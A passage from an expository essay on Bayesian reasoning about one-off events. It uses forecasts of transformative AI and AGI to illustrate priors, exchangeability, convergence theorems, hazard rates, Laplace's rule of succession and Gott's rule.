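# Bayesian updating and forecasts of events that occur only once, such as transformative AI

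## What it means to give a probability to an event without precedent

In Bayesian updating, a forecaster starts with a probability for some claim and uses Bayes' theorem to revise it when new evidence comes in. Most everyday uses of the method rely on a large record of past cases. A spam filter, for instance, uses many messages that people have already sorted.

Forecasters also apply the method to events that have no past cases. An event is one-off if it can happen at most once in the process being forecast, so it has no earlier instances to count. The arrival of transformative AI is a much-debated example. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy informally defined transformative AI as AI that changes human history at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as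 well as a human can.

Transformative AI and AGI overlap, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, note that Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the wider term, since a technology could transform the world while still falling short of some human abilities. They make the definition measurable by splitting it in two. Aligned transformative AI has goals that match human values and pushes growth in world output above 30% a year, roughly ten times the usual rate. Unaligned AI causes human extinction. Other authors use different definitions, and the choice of definition affects the probability. A forecaster can consistently give 40% to AGI by a certain year and 15% to growth of 30% by the same year, because these are different events.

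### Bayes' rule

The prior is the probability of a claim H before the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence E if H is true, and the posterior is the probability of H once the evidence is in. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, put the rule for moving from prior to posterior this way: after observing E, a person's belief in H should equal the belief she previously had in H given E, which is P(H and E) divided by P(E). Writing out the same expression for not-H and dividing one by the other makes P(E) drop out, which leaves the odds form of the rule:

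P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The posterior odds of a hypothesis equal its prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a city is building a railway tunnel, and Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that it will open on schedule, which is odds of 1 to 4. The contractor then finishes the digging on time. She judges that this had a 90% chance if the tunnel will open on schedule and a 30% chance if it will not, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her new odds are 3 to 4, or about 43%.

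Ben agrees with Anna about what the digging shows, but he has seen a lot of tunnels and started at 1%. His odds go from 1 to 99 up to 3 to 99, or about 3%. Neither has made a mistake. One more finding of the same strength would take Anna past even odds, while Ben would need four more, provided that none of them repeats another. With enough evidence, their probabilities would end up close together wherever they started, unless one of them started at exactly 0 or 1, which no evidence can change. For a one-off event, there may be little evidence until the event is over, in which case most of the difference between Anna's and Ben's probabilities remains.

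### Two readings of probability

The formula is the same under both of the established views of what its probabilities mean. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) traces both views to the seventeenth century, when mathematicians worked out the chances in dice and card games, which players can repeat as often as they like. Blaise Pascal then applied the same mathematics to the question of whether God exists, where no repetition is conceivable.

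On the frequency reading, a probability is a feature of a long series of similar events. Richard von Mises, who gave this view a rigorous form in 1919, called such a series a collective and defined the probability of an outcome as the value that its relative frequency approaches as the series gets longer. Yap, in *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now*, describes his example of "Mr. X", a forty-year-old in a group of insured men of whom a fraction of 0.011 died within the year. Von Mises thought it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr. X himself has a probability of 0.011 of dying, because the number describes the group. Mr. X also belongs to the smaller group of married men within that group, and to larger groups that include women, and each may have its own death rate.

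Yap adds that a unique event is an even harder case because no sensible collective contains it. On this reading, "the probability of transformative AI by 2040" has no value, not even an unknown one.

The other reading takes a probability to be a degree of belief. Ramsey wanted a way to measure such degrees, and he did not trust introspection, because people often have no feeling whatever about the things of which they are most certain. He proposed to look at action instead. His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the right road and sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. Let r be the value to him of reaching the right place, w the value of reaching the wrong one, and f(d) the trouble of walking a distance d to ask. Asking gains him r − w, but only if he would otherwise have gone wrong, which has a probability of 1 − p. It is worth the walk as long as f(d)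 is smaller than (r − w)(1 − p). So if d is the greatest distance he would go, his belief that he is on the right road is

p = 1 − f(d) / (r − w)

In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads decides whether to ask for directions. If the right destination is worth 100 units more to him than the wrong one, and he would accept at most 20 units of trouble to ask, he is 80% confident that he has picked the right road. Ramsey justifies this calculation by imagining the traveller making the same choice many times, though the traveller may face it only once in his life.

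Betting is a neater way to make the same measurement, by finding the worst odds a person will accept. Ramsey thought the method sound but inexact, because people may like or dislike gambling for its own sake, and an extra pound means less to someone who already has many. The second problem is unusually serious for transformative AI. Chow and his co-authors point out that people who expect explosive growth also expect extra money to matter less to them afterwards, and no one could collect winnings after extinction. Ramsey's remedy was to define the stakes in units of what the person values rather than in money.

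If a person's beliefs, measured in this way, break the ordinary rules of probability, he can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and also 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does not. He pays $1.20 and gets back $1.00 in either case. At about the same time as Ramsey, and independently of him, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti also treated beliefs as betting prices and saw that consistency protects against a sure loss. He went further than Ramsey and held, according to Berkovitz in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, that no objective interpretation of probability makes sense.

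Only the degree-of-belief reading applies directly to a one-off event. Frequencies can still serve as evidence, since a person who knows how often similar events have happened will usually take that into account. But she has to decide which events are similar (the choice of a reference class), and Ramsey conceded that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### Keynes's objection

In *The General Theory of Employment*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1937) ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. His most uncertain examples were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the position of private wealth-owners in 1970. He wrote that there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability for these: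 "We simply do not know." A forecast of transformative AI belongs in this last group and resembles two of its examples quite closely.

The standard reply comes from the betting view. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* explains that, on this view, if a person's odds for or against any event reveal her probability for it, there is no line between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. The bets don't have to be formal ones. Ramsey remarked that "all our lives we are in a sense betting", since even going to the station is a bet that the train will run. Suppose a company can spend $1 million on a precaution that will save it $20 million if some unprecedented event happens within ten years. The board has to pay or decline, even if it refuses to discuss probabilities. Leaving aside interest and any dislike of risk, a board that pays is acting as if the probability were at least 5%, and one that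 declines as if it were at most 5%.

Keynes had already granted most of this. In the next sentence of the same passage, he says that the need to act makes people behave just as if they had a proper calculation behind them. He was interested in how they do this. In his account, they assume that the future will resemble the present more than experience warrants, take prevailing opinion to be a correct summary of what is coming, and copy one another. He thought views formed this way were liable to sudden and violent change.

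The reply therefore shows only that an observer can extract a number, or at least a bound on one, from anyone who has to act. Keynes was asking what grounds there are for the number, and a 5% that comes from years of study looks the same as a 5% that a board has picked up from its competitors. Keynes and Ramsey also had different standards for belief. Keynes had argued in 1921 that evidence supports a conclusion to a degree fixed by logic, and that this degree cannot always be expressed as a number. Ramsey answered that he could not perceive any such logical relations and doubted that others could, given how little they agreed about them. Keynes's complaint has no force if consistency is all that anyone can ask of a belief, but if a belief ought to have grounds as well, the betting argument does not answer him.

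### Three kinds of event

How much evidence supports a probability depends a good deal on the kind of event. Rain is a repeated event, so forecasters can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days to which they gave a 30% chance. Even for repeated events, though, probabilities are not wholly objective. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the medical details of an invented couple, both aged 70, into five online calculators of heart disease risk. The husband's estimated risk ranged from 25% to 53% and the wife's from 11% to 27%, because the researchers behind each calculator had chosen their own variables, data and statistical technique. But new patients keep arriving, and in time their histories can show which calculator is more accurate.

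No civilisation has experienced an asteroid impact as large as the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, so human experience gives us no cases to count. But astronomers can survey the asteroids that cross the Earth's path and calculate their orbits, and geologists can date old craters. Scientists do not seriously dispute the physics that connects these observations to the chance of an impact. A lack of precedent in recorded history is therefore no great obstacle to a well-founded probability, as long as people agree on how the event would come about.

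Transformative AI would happen only once, and the forecasting methods that Chow and his co-authors describe make quite different assumptions about what would cause it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model estimates how much computation the human brain performs and predicts when computers will match it. Tom Davidson's 2023 model adapts the economics of long-run growth. Other researchers survey specialists. A critic can reject the premise of any of these methods, for example by denying that brain-sized computing power is what the technology lacks. Researchers also dispute the later steps in the causal chain. In some growth models AI can produce explosive economic growth, while in others a few tasks that resist automation hold everything else back. The resulting forecasts therefore differ by decades.

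Some cases fall between these kinds. Gilboa and Marinacci discuss an investor whose beach resort depends on global warming. She has one planet to learn from, past warmings are few and known only indirectly, and present conditions differ from earlier ones. Forecasters of transformative AI face the same difficulties, though a climate forecaster can at least use the physics of the atmosphere.

### Where a prior could come from

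The most influential argument that a rational person needs probabilities for everything is a theorem that the American statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. He showed that anyone whose choices satisfy six conditions, most of which look hard to refuse, behaves as if she had a probability for every event and maximised her expected satisfaction. Gilboa and Marinacci point out that the theorem gives a person a reason to have some prior but doesn't help her choose one. They add that if she has good reasons for her prior, other people should come to share it, and if she has none, it is odd to base important decisions on it.

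Consistency alone rules out very little. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004), in *Rationality of Belief*, describe a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He fails his exams, applies Bayes' rule, and concludes that his professors are not clever enough to recognise his ideas. He updates correctly, because no evidence can lower a prior of 1, but he is still deluded. Ramsey thought it meaningless to ask which initial degrees of belief logic justifies. He instead looked for the difference between reasonable and unreasonable opinion in the habits by which people form their beliefs.

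One old proposal for filling the gap is the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour one over another. It works for dice but not for the date of an event. A forecaster who knows nothing might give 50% to transformative AI arriving before 2040, because it either will or will not. By the same reasoning she would give 50% to its arriving before 2050, which would commit her to a zero probability of its arriving in the 2040s. Gilboa and Marinacci make the same point with temperature rises of four and five degrees.

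Von Mises had a further doubt about the principle, which Yap quotes. Most people will say that the centre of gravity of an unfamiliar cube is probably in the middle. They appear to be reasoning from ignorance, but von Mises thought that they were relying on all the other cubes they had handled. If he was right, some priors that look like pure guesses rest on past cases that the forecaster has not named, and other people can inspect those cases once she names them. It is much less clear which past cases a prior for transformative AI could rest on. A forecaster who wants to be consistent must still have some prior, so she needs to know what makes one prior better supported than another when the event has no past instances.

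## How learning about a fixed parameter works, and what a one-off transition does to it

The choice of prior matters much less when an event repeats, because the forecaster can learn from each new case. Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, describe the standard form of this learning with three ingredients. It needs an unknown constant, or parameter, θ, such as the chance that a bent coin lands heads. It also needs a prior over the values that θ might take, and a likelihood for each value. After applying Bayes' rule to the data, the forecaster predicts the next observation by averaging over the values of θ, weighting each by its posterior probability:

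P(next observation | data) = ∫ P(next observation | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online course in computational economics, describes two people watching tosses of the same coin. The sceptic's prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and eight tails, and the optimist's to eight heads and one tail. With priors of this kind, the averaging can be done by counting. If a and b are the imaginary heads and tails, and k of n real tosses land heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is (a + k) / (a + b + n). The sceptic therefore starts at 11% and the optimist at 89%. In a simulation with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, 386 of the first 600 tosses came up heads, which brings the sceptic to 63.5% and the optimist to 64.7%. Both also become more certain, as the standard deviation of each posterior falls from about 10 percentage points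 to about 2.

### Where the parameter comes from

A coin's shape stays the same from toss to toss, so it is natural to say that the coin has an unknown bias. It is less obvious that a sequence of years or patients has any such constant. De Finetti found that for such a constant to appear, a person has to regard the observations as exchangeable, which means that their order does not affect their joint probability. If 1 stands for a success and 0 for a failure, she gives 011, 101 and 110 the same probability. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, shows that exchangeability reduces how many numbers she needs to give a probability to every possible sequence of N observations from 2^N − 1 to N, or from 1,023 to 10 for ten observations.

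De Finetti's theorem concerns a sequence that could go on without limit. If a person regards every finite stretch of it as exchangeable, there is a distribution F for which

P(z₁, …, z_N) = ∫ θ^s (1 − θ)^(N − s) dF(θ)

where s is the number of successes among the N observations. The expression inside the integral is the probability of the sequence if each observation were a toss of a coin with bias θ. She therefore has the same beliefs as someone who thinks that there is a coin with an unknown bias and whose prior over that bias is F. The parameter θ is the share of successes that she expects to see in the long run. Poirier points out that the existence of a prior is a conclusion of this theorem and not an assumption.

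The theorem requires little of the physical world, as an example with an urn shows. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball, and whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour. The probability of drawing red, red, black in that order is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, and the other two orders have the same probability. The draws are exchangeable even though the contents of the urn change every time, so a person can predict them as if they were tosses of a coin whose bias was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. No such coin exists, which is why de Finetti regarded parameters as useful fictions. As Poirier explains, the theorem commits a person to believing that the long-run share exists, but she may be wrong. The theorem also does not guarantee that her predictions will be good.

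A permanent transition breaks exchangeability. If 0 stands for a year before the transition and 1 for a year after it, the sequence 0011 is possible but 0101 is not. Exchangeability would make them equally probable, because both contain two ones. Someone who believes that transformative AI would change the world permanently can still treat the years before it as exchangeable with one another, and learn what they have in common. But this doesn't justify applying what she learns to the years afterwards.

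### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Several theorems support the idea that enough data will make the prior irrelevant, each with its own conditions.

In 1949 the American mathematician Joseph Doob proved one of the earliest convergence theorems for Bayesian updating. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out its assumptions. The theorem assumes that the true value of θ is drawn from the forecaster's prior and that the observations are independent given that value. It also assumes that different values of θ imply different probabilities for the data, which statisticians call identifiability. Under these assumptions, the posterior will almost certainly concentrate around the true value as observations accumulate.

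"Almost certainly" here means with probability 1 according to the forecaster's prior. So the theorem holds even for a forecaster who is certain of one value from the start, although she will learn the truth only if that value is right. Miller accepts that the theorem is not much use for a badly chosen prior. He replies that if there are finitely many unknown numbers and the prior spreads its weight over all their possible values, learning can fail only on a negligibly small set of values. But she cannot tell from the theorem whether the actual value is in that set, and the set can be very large when there are infinitely many unknowns.

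In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem about two people, Anna and Ben, who have different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. If Ben gives zero probability to everything that Anna gives zero probability to, he can be certain that her probabilities for all future events will come arbitrarily close to his. If the reverse also holds, Anna can be certain of this too. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and testing opinions*, show that this condition is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. Two people who are certain of different biases for a coin, say 30% and 75%, will never agree, however often they see it tossed.

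People who do meet the condition may still take a long time to agree. QuantEcon drew 80 coins at random from the sceptic's prior, simulated 2,000 tosses of each, and measured the largest gap between the sceptic's and the optimist's probabilities for any future event. The gap, which can range from 0 to 1, averaged 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The five slowest coins all had less than a 0.4% chance of landing heads. Agreement was slowest for these rare events because the optimist's prior gave almost no weight to values so close to zero.

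For a one-off event, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that people's views of the aftermath will get any closer before the event happens. Anna and Ben may expect very different growth rates after transformative AI but agree on which rates are possible, in which case the theorem applies to them. If the transition happens, they will end up agreeing about the new growth rate, but only because they will then be able to measure it.

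Both theorems assume that the truth is among the possibilities that the forecaster considers. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk, in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, asked what happens when it is not. He showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a fixed set of parameter values. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) restates the result in the form that economists use, in which these are the values that minimise

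D(P ‖ Q_θ) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q_θ(y)]

Here P(y) is the actual probability of an observation y, and Q_θ(y) is its probability under the model with parameter θ. The sum is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model, so it measures how much evidence a typical observation provides against the model. Learning leads to the available model with the smallest sum.

Suppose a coin is fair, but Carla believes that its chance of heads must be either 30% or 75%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth is 0.087 for 30% and 0.144 for 75%, so 30% is closer to the truth by this measure. If she starts by giving the two options equal probability and then sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood ratio is 289 to 1 in favour of 30%, and she becomes more than 99% sure that the fair coin has a 30% chance of heads. Had her options been 30% and 70%, which are equally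 far from the truth, her opinion would have kept swinging between them as long as she kept tossing. Berk gives an example in which the posterior never settles. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, add that even convergence on the nearest model requires stronger assumptions than statisticians usually make.

A narrow posterior is therefore no sign that a model is correct. Only observations that have already been made can count against a model, so one that describes the present world perfectly but the world after a transition very badly will look perfect until the transition happens.

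### Switches that recur and a switch that happens once

Change does not by itself prevent learning. Economists use regime-switching models for economies that alternate between ordinary years and slumps. In a simple version, each regime has its own average growth rate and a fixed chance each year of switching to the other. Suppose a country has had 20 slumps in 150 years, with 30 slump years and 120 ordinary ones. A slump then follows an ordinary year about 17% of the time, give or take 3 percentage points. If growth in slump years has a standard deviation of 2 points, 30 of those years are enough to estimate average slump growth to within about 0.4 points.

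*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) supplies the theory behind this kind of model. It replaces exchangeability with the weaker judgment that two sequences are equally probable if they start in the same state and contain the same number of moves of each type. With 0 for an ordinary year and 1 for a slump, 001011 and 010011 are equally probable under this judgment because each starts at 0 and contains one move from 0 to 0, two from 0 to 1, one from 1 to 0 and one from 1 to 1. Diaconis and Freedman proved that, for a recurrent process, meaning one that keeps returning to its starting state, someone who makes this judgment has the same beliefs as someone who thinks there are fixed but unknown chances of moving between states. Slumps and recoveries meet the recurrence condition, but a change that is never reversed does not.

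Let μ₀ be average growth before a permanent transition and μ₁ average growth after it, and suppose that the forecaster's prior treats the two as independent. She has n years of data, all from before the transition. Bayes' rule gives

p(μ₀, μ₁ | data) ∝ p(μ₀) p(μ₁) × f(x₁ | μ₀) × … × f(x_n | μ₀)

where f(x | μ₀) is the probability density of growth x in a year when average growth is μ₀. None of the factors for the data contains μ₁. Summing over the possible values of μ₀ therefore leaves p(μ₁ | data) = p(μ₁), and her posterior for growth in the new world is simply her prior. More years of the same kind will not alter this. In the language of Doob's theorem, μ₁ is not identifiable from this record, because every value of it gives the same probabilities for the data she has.

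Her prior might connect μ₀ and μ₁. If she is confident that growth after the transition will be ten times what it was before, then once she learns that μ₀ is 2%, she can infer that μ₁ is 20%. The data then change her view of μ₁, but only through the factor of ten, which she has not observed either.

Epstein and Schneider make a similar point with urns of five balls. In one example, a coin toss at the start decides the colour of one ball, which stays the same in every urn. For each draw, a new administrator chooses the other four balls. He knows nothing about earlier urns and is told only to include at least one black ball and one white. Someone who sees the draws can reasonably try to learn the permanent ball's colour, but Epstein and Schneider think she can also reasonably expect to learn nothing about the administrators' future choices. Even if she became certain that the permanent ball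 was black, the next urn could contain two, three or four black balls, so the chance of drawing black could be anything from 40% to 80%. They object to the standard Bayesian model because it assumes "agents who are implausibly ambitious about what they can learn in complicated environments". A forecaster of a permanent transition is in a worse position than this observer, who at least sees a draw from each urn.

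### 150 years of growth

Suppose an economy has 150 years of records in which annual growth averaged 2%, with a standard deviation of 2%. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average is

2% / √150 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

A forecaster who starts from a wide prior can be 95% sure that the underlying average lies between about 1.7% and 2.3%. Her uncertainty about next year is much greater, at about 2 percentage points either way. Almost all of it comes from ordinary year-to-year variation, so another century of data would hardly reduce it.

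Now suppose she wants the probability that growth next year will exceed 30%, the threshold that Chow and his co-authors use for transformative AI. That is 14 standard deviations above the mean, so if growth follows a bell curve, the probability is less than one in 10^40. The number is this small because she assumed that next year will come from the same distribution as all the others, not because 150 years of evidence support such a strong conclusion.

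If she drops this assumption, she has to replace it with something. Suppose she gives a 1% chance to a transition by next year, after which growth would average 30% with the same spread as before. Her probability of growth above 30% is now about 0.5%, half of the 1%. Nearly all of that probability comes from the 1% chance and the 30% average, both of which she chose herself, and her precise estimate of the 2% average barely affects it.

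Two people could hold these very different views and agree about every year on record. Both would have predicted the past equally well, except that the absence of a transition is evidence against whichever view made one more likely in those years.

### Writing the transition into the model

That last qualification is the basis of a good Bayesian defence. A forecaster can include the transition in her model by adding a hazard rate, h, which is the chance each year that the transition happens, given that it has not happened yet. If h is the same every year, each of her 150 uneventful years is evidence about it. Her model now allows for a change, and Bayes' rule determines exactly how she should revise h.

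The table shows how four possible values of h compare.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of no transition in 150 years | Chance of a transition in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 86% | 5% |
| 1% | 22% | 39% |
| 5% | 0.05% | 92% |

The record is strong evidence against a hazard of 5%, under which such a long wait would be very unlikely. It barely distinguishes 0.1% from zero, since the likelihood ratio is only about 1.2. The ratio between 0.1% and 1% is 3.9 in favour of the lower figure. That is modest evidence, and the difference between those two hazards matters a great deal to anyone planning for the next 50 years.

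Suppose Anna and Ben both think that the annual hazard is either 0.1% or 1%. Anna starts with a 10% probability for the higher figure and Ben with 90%. After 150 years without a transition, Anna's probability has fallen to about 3% and Ben's to about 70%. Anna therefore puts the chance of a transition in the next 50 years at about 6%, and Ben at about 29%. Their forecasts differ because they started with different probabilities. Spreading the prior over every possible hazard rate gives a general formula for the probability of an event that has never happened, but the formula still depends on the shape of that prior.

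These calculations depend on h having been constant. If the transition was impossible before computers existed, only 70 of the 150 years count, and the likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 1% falls from 3.9 to 1.9. If the hazard has been rising as the technology improves, its future values are new unknowns, and the forecaster can learn about them from earlier years only by making assumptions about how the hazard rises.

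Even the transition itself would not settle the value of h. Suppose Carla gives equal prior probability to hazards of 0.1% and 1%, and the transition happens in year 151. The probability of 150 quiet years followed by a transition is 0.09% under the lower hazard and 0.22% under the higher one, so her probability for the higher one becomes 72%. It stays there permanently, because the transition cannot happen again and later years contain no further evidence about h. *Classical Subjective Expected Utility* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2012) shows that people fully learn the true model if each model gives zero probability to a set of records that has probability one under a rival model. An endless series of coin tosses satisfies this condition, because each possible bias leads to its own long-run share of heads. Two positive hazard rates for a one-off event do not, because the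 transition could happen in any given year under either.

A model can therefore include a parameter that an observer cannot learn. Jackson, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1999), in *Bayesian Representation of Stochastic Processes under Learning*, point out that any random process has infinitely many Bayesian descriptions, and they look for descriptions whose components an observer can learn. For example, an observer could describe the tosses of a fair coin by saying that the entire endless sequence was fixed in advance and is the unknown parameter. After 100 tosses, she would know the first 100 entries and still give heads a 50% chance on the next one. The date of a one-off transition is a parameter of much the same kind. Each year without a transition rules out one more date, and her beliefs about the remaining dates depend on the hazard rates she considered plausible to begin with.

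The defence does make the forecaster's assumptions explicit. Anna and Ben can now see that they disagree about a hazard rate, and that the quiet years are compatible with both figures. To narrow that disagreement, they would need a different kind of evidence, such as how often comparable transitions have happened elsewhere, or an account of what would cause this one and how near those causes are.

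## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

Anna and Ben considered only two hazard rates for the transition. A forecaster can instead spread her prior over every possible rate and average across them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace did this in the eighteenth century with the simplest prior, and forecasters still often start from his formula when an event has no precedent.

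### Laplace's rule of succession

Suppose that each trial, for instance each year, has the same unknown chance p of producing the event. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures the posterior density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, where the factor n + 1 makes the total probability equal 1. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p under this density:

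∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)^n dp = 1 / (n + 2)

If s of the n trials had succeeded, the same calculation would give (s + 1) / (n + 2), which is the counting rule for coin tosses with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Without the imaginary success, the rule would give any event that has never happened a probability of zero.

To forecast several years ahead, the forecaster multiplies together each year's chance of failure, revised on the assumption that every earlier year was a failure. Most of the terms cancel, and the chance of m more failures after n failures is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). Historians usually date the start of AI research to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2026 that makes 70 years without AGI, so under Laplace's rule the chance of AGI is 1/72, or 1.4%, in the next year and 10/81, or 12.3%, in the next ten years.

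These figures look sensible, but the rule gives strange answers for earlier dates. Before the first year of research, n is 0, so the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in that year and a 91% chance within ten years. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson argues that these numbers don't account for something people already knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. He adds that if the rule's estimates were too high in 1956, they will still be too high after they are updated on the failures since then.

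### Virtual successes and the first-trial probability

Davidson's remedy is to let the forecaster choose the imaginary observations herself. If she starts with v virtual successes and w virtual failures, her first-trial probability is f = v / (v + w), so the imaginary observations number v/f in total. After n real failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

v / (v/f + n)

The value of f sets the forecaster's starting estimate, and v sets how quickly failures lower it. Laplace's rule is the case in which v = 1 and f = 1/2. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 trials fail. Her estimate falls to 1/600 if v = 0.1, to 1/150 if v = 1, and only to 1/105 if v = 10. A large v suits someone who has seen many similar projects take similar lengths of time, while a small v suits someone who thinks the task will turn out to be either easy or close to impossible.

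Davidson chose v by asking which revisions seemed reasonable. If the yearly chance really is 1%, the probability of 50 failures in a row is about 60%, so he thought that cutting the estimate to 1/600 after such a run would be an overreaction. He also thought that 100 failures should lower the estimate below 1/110, the result when v = 10. He settled on values between 0.5 and 1.

The formula is easiest to interpret when v = 1. The number of virtual failures is then w = 1/f − 1, and the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is

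m / (w + n + m)

With no failures yet, this probability reaches 50% when m = w. An f of 1/300 therefore gives a 50% chance of success within 299 trials. A forecaster with this f is in the same position as someone who started with Laplace's prior and then saw 298 trials fail.

### Decades, years and seconds

Laplace's rule also gives different answers depending on the unit of time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates this with two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for ten years. Ada treats the decade as one failed trial and gives a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also be quiet. Byron counts each year as a failed trial and gives a chance of 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because the rule assigns a 50% chance to an earthquake in the first trial, so before seeing any data Ada would have put the chance of an earthquake within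 a decade at 50% and Byron would have put it at 91%.

To solve this, Sevilla and Erdil first replace the chance per trial with a rate λ, the average number of events per unit of time. The probability of no event in a time t is then e^(−λt). They look for a prior over λ that stays the same whether people measure time in days or years, and find that its density must be proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, this prior gives a probability of (1 + t/T)^(−S) that the next t years will contain none.

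The formula fails when S = 0, because it then equals 1 for every t, which would make the event certain never to happen. The 1/λ prior puts unlimited weight on rates close to zero, and quiet years do nothing to reduce it. Sevilla and Erdil therefore add one virtual success, which gives

P(no event in the next t years | none in the past T years) = T / (T + t)

Applying Laplace's rule to shorter and shorter trials gives the same result. If Ada and Byron both counted in seconds, they would agree on a chance of almost exactly 1/2.

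The added success makes very low rates less probable. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the record is still short. When T, the length of the record, is close to zero, the rule implies that the event is almost certain to happen in any period, however brief.

The two rules give closer estimates as an event recurs, just as the sceptic and the optimist moved closer with repeated tosses. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. From only the last three such earthquakes, their rule gave 62% and Laplace's rule, with months as trials, gave 76%. From the last 14, their rule gave 55.6% and Laplace's, now with years as trials, gave 60.5%.

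### Gott's rule

The American astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had published the same formula in 1993, with a quite different argument. He assumed that an observer sees a process at a random moment in its lifetime. If the process is T years old, it will last at least another t years if the observer has arrived in the first T / (T + t) of its total lifetime, and the probability of that is T / (T + t). A process therefore has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. By his rule, it had a 29% chance of standing for at least 20 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

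When Gott's rule is applied to AGI, the process is the wait for it, now 70 years long. The two derivations agree because both use only the length of the record. Davidson gives the example of someone who hears that a building is a month old and guesses that it will stand for another month, despite knowing that most buildings last much longer.

The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful. In the online discussion of Open Philanthropy's report, one reader pointed out that more people ask about the timing of AGI as its arrival gets closer. If the number of people asking doubles at regular intervals, about half of everyone who ever asks will do so in the last interval before AGI arrives. A typical asker would then be much closer to its arrival than Gott's rule implies.

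A forecaster can avoid the problem of units without either rule by choosing f to match her beliefs about a fixed period. Suppose she thinks that a new field like AI had a 10% chance of success in its first 20 years. With v = 1, f is then 1/181 if each trial lasts a year and 1/2,161 if each lasts a month. After 70 years of failure, both values give a 3.8% chance of success in the next ten years.

### Seventy years without AGI

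The table compares five priors. Each assumes one virtual success, and where the rule requires trials, each year counts as one. None of the figures reflects what AI systems can already do, which is a separate kind of evidence.

| Rule | Chance of AGI by 2026, as judged in 1956 | Chance of AGI by 2036, if there is none by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace (f = 1/2) | 98.6% | 12.3% |
| Time-invariant rule | undefined | 12.5% |
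| f = 1/100 | 41% | 5.6% |
| f = 1/300 | 19% | 2.6% |
| f = 1/1000 | 6.5% | 0.9% |

The time-invariant rule has no entry for 1956 because it can't give a probability until some years have passed without AGI. Its forecast for 2036 is close to Laplace's, since the unit of time hardly matters after such a long record. Davidson notes that this is true only because Laplace's rule would have assigned a high probability to AGI existing by then.

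The forecasts all use the same 70 failures, but they differ by a factor of 13 because they assume different numbers of virtual failures, w. With v = 1, the chance by 2036 is 10 / (w + 80), where 80 is the 70 years so far plus the ten still to come. The value of w is 1 under Laplace's rule, 99 when f is 1/100, and 999 when f is 1/1000. In the last case, the virtual failures outnumber the real ones by 14 to 1.

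Changing v makes less difference within the range Davidson considers reasonable. With f at 1/100, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast from 5.6% to 3.9%. With f at 1/1000, the same change lowers the forecast by less than a tenth of a percentage point. More extreme values of v make more difference. With f at 1/100, the forecast is 1.2% when v is 0.1 and 8.9% when v is 10.

The decades of failure lower a high initial forecast much more than a low one. They cut Laplace's ten-year forecast from 91% to 12.3%, but when f is 1/1000 the forecast falls only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Davidson concludes that the record gives good reason to doubt anyone who was confident of early success, but little reason to think AGI very unlikely in the near future. In this model, someone who now gives AGI a 1% chance within ten years must have started with a forecast almost as low in 1956, so the failures explain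 little of her scepticism.

### Allowing for "never"

Every rule in the table implies that AGI will arrive eventually, because the chance approaches 100% as the period gets longer. A forecaster who thinks AGI may be impossible can assign some of her prior probability to "never" and divide the rest among the possible values of p.

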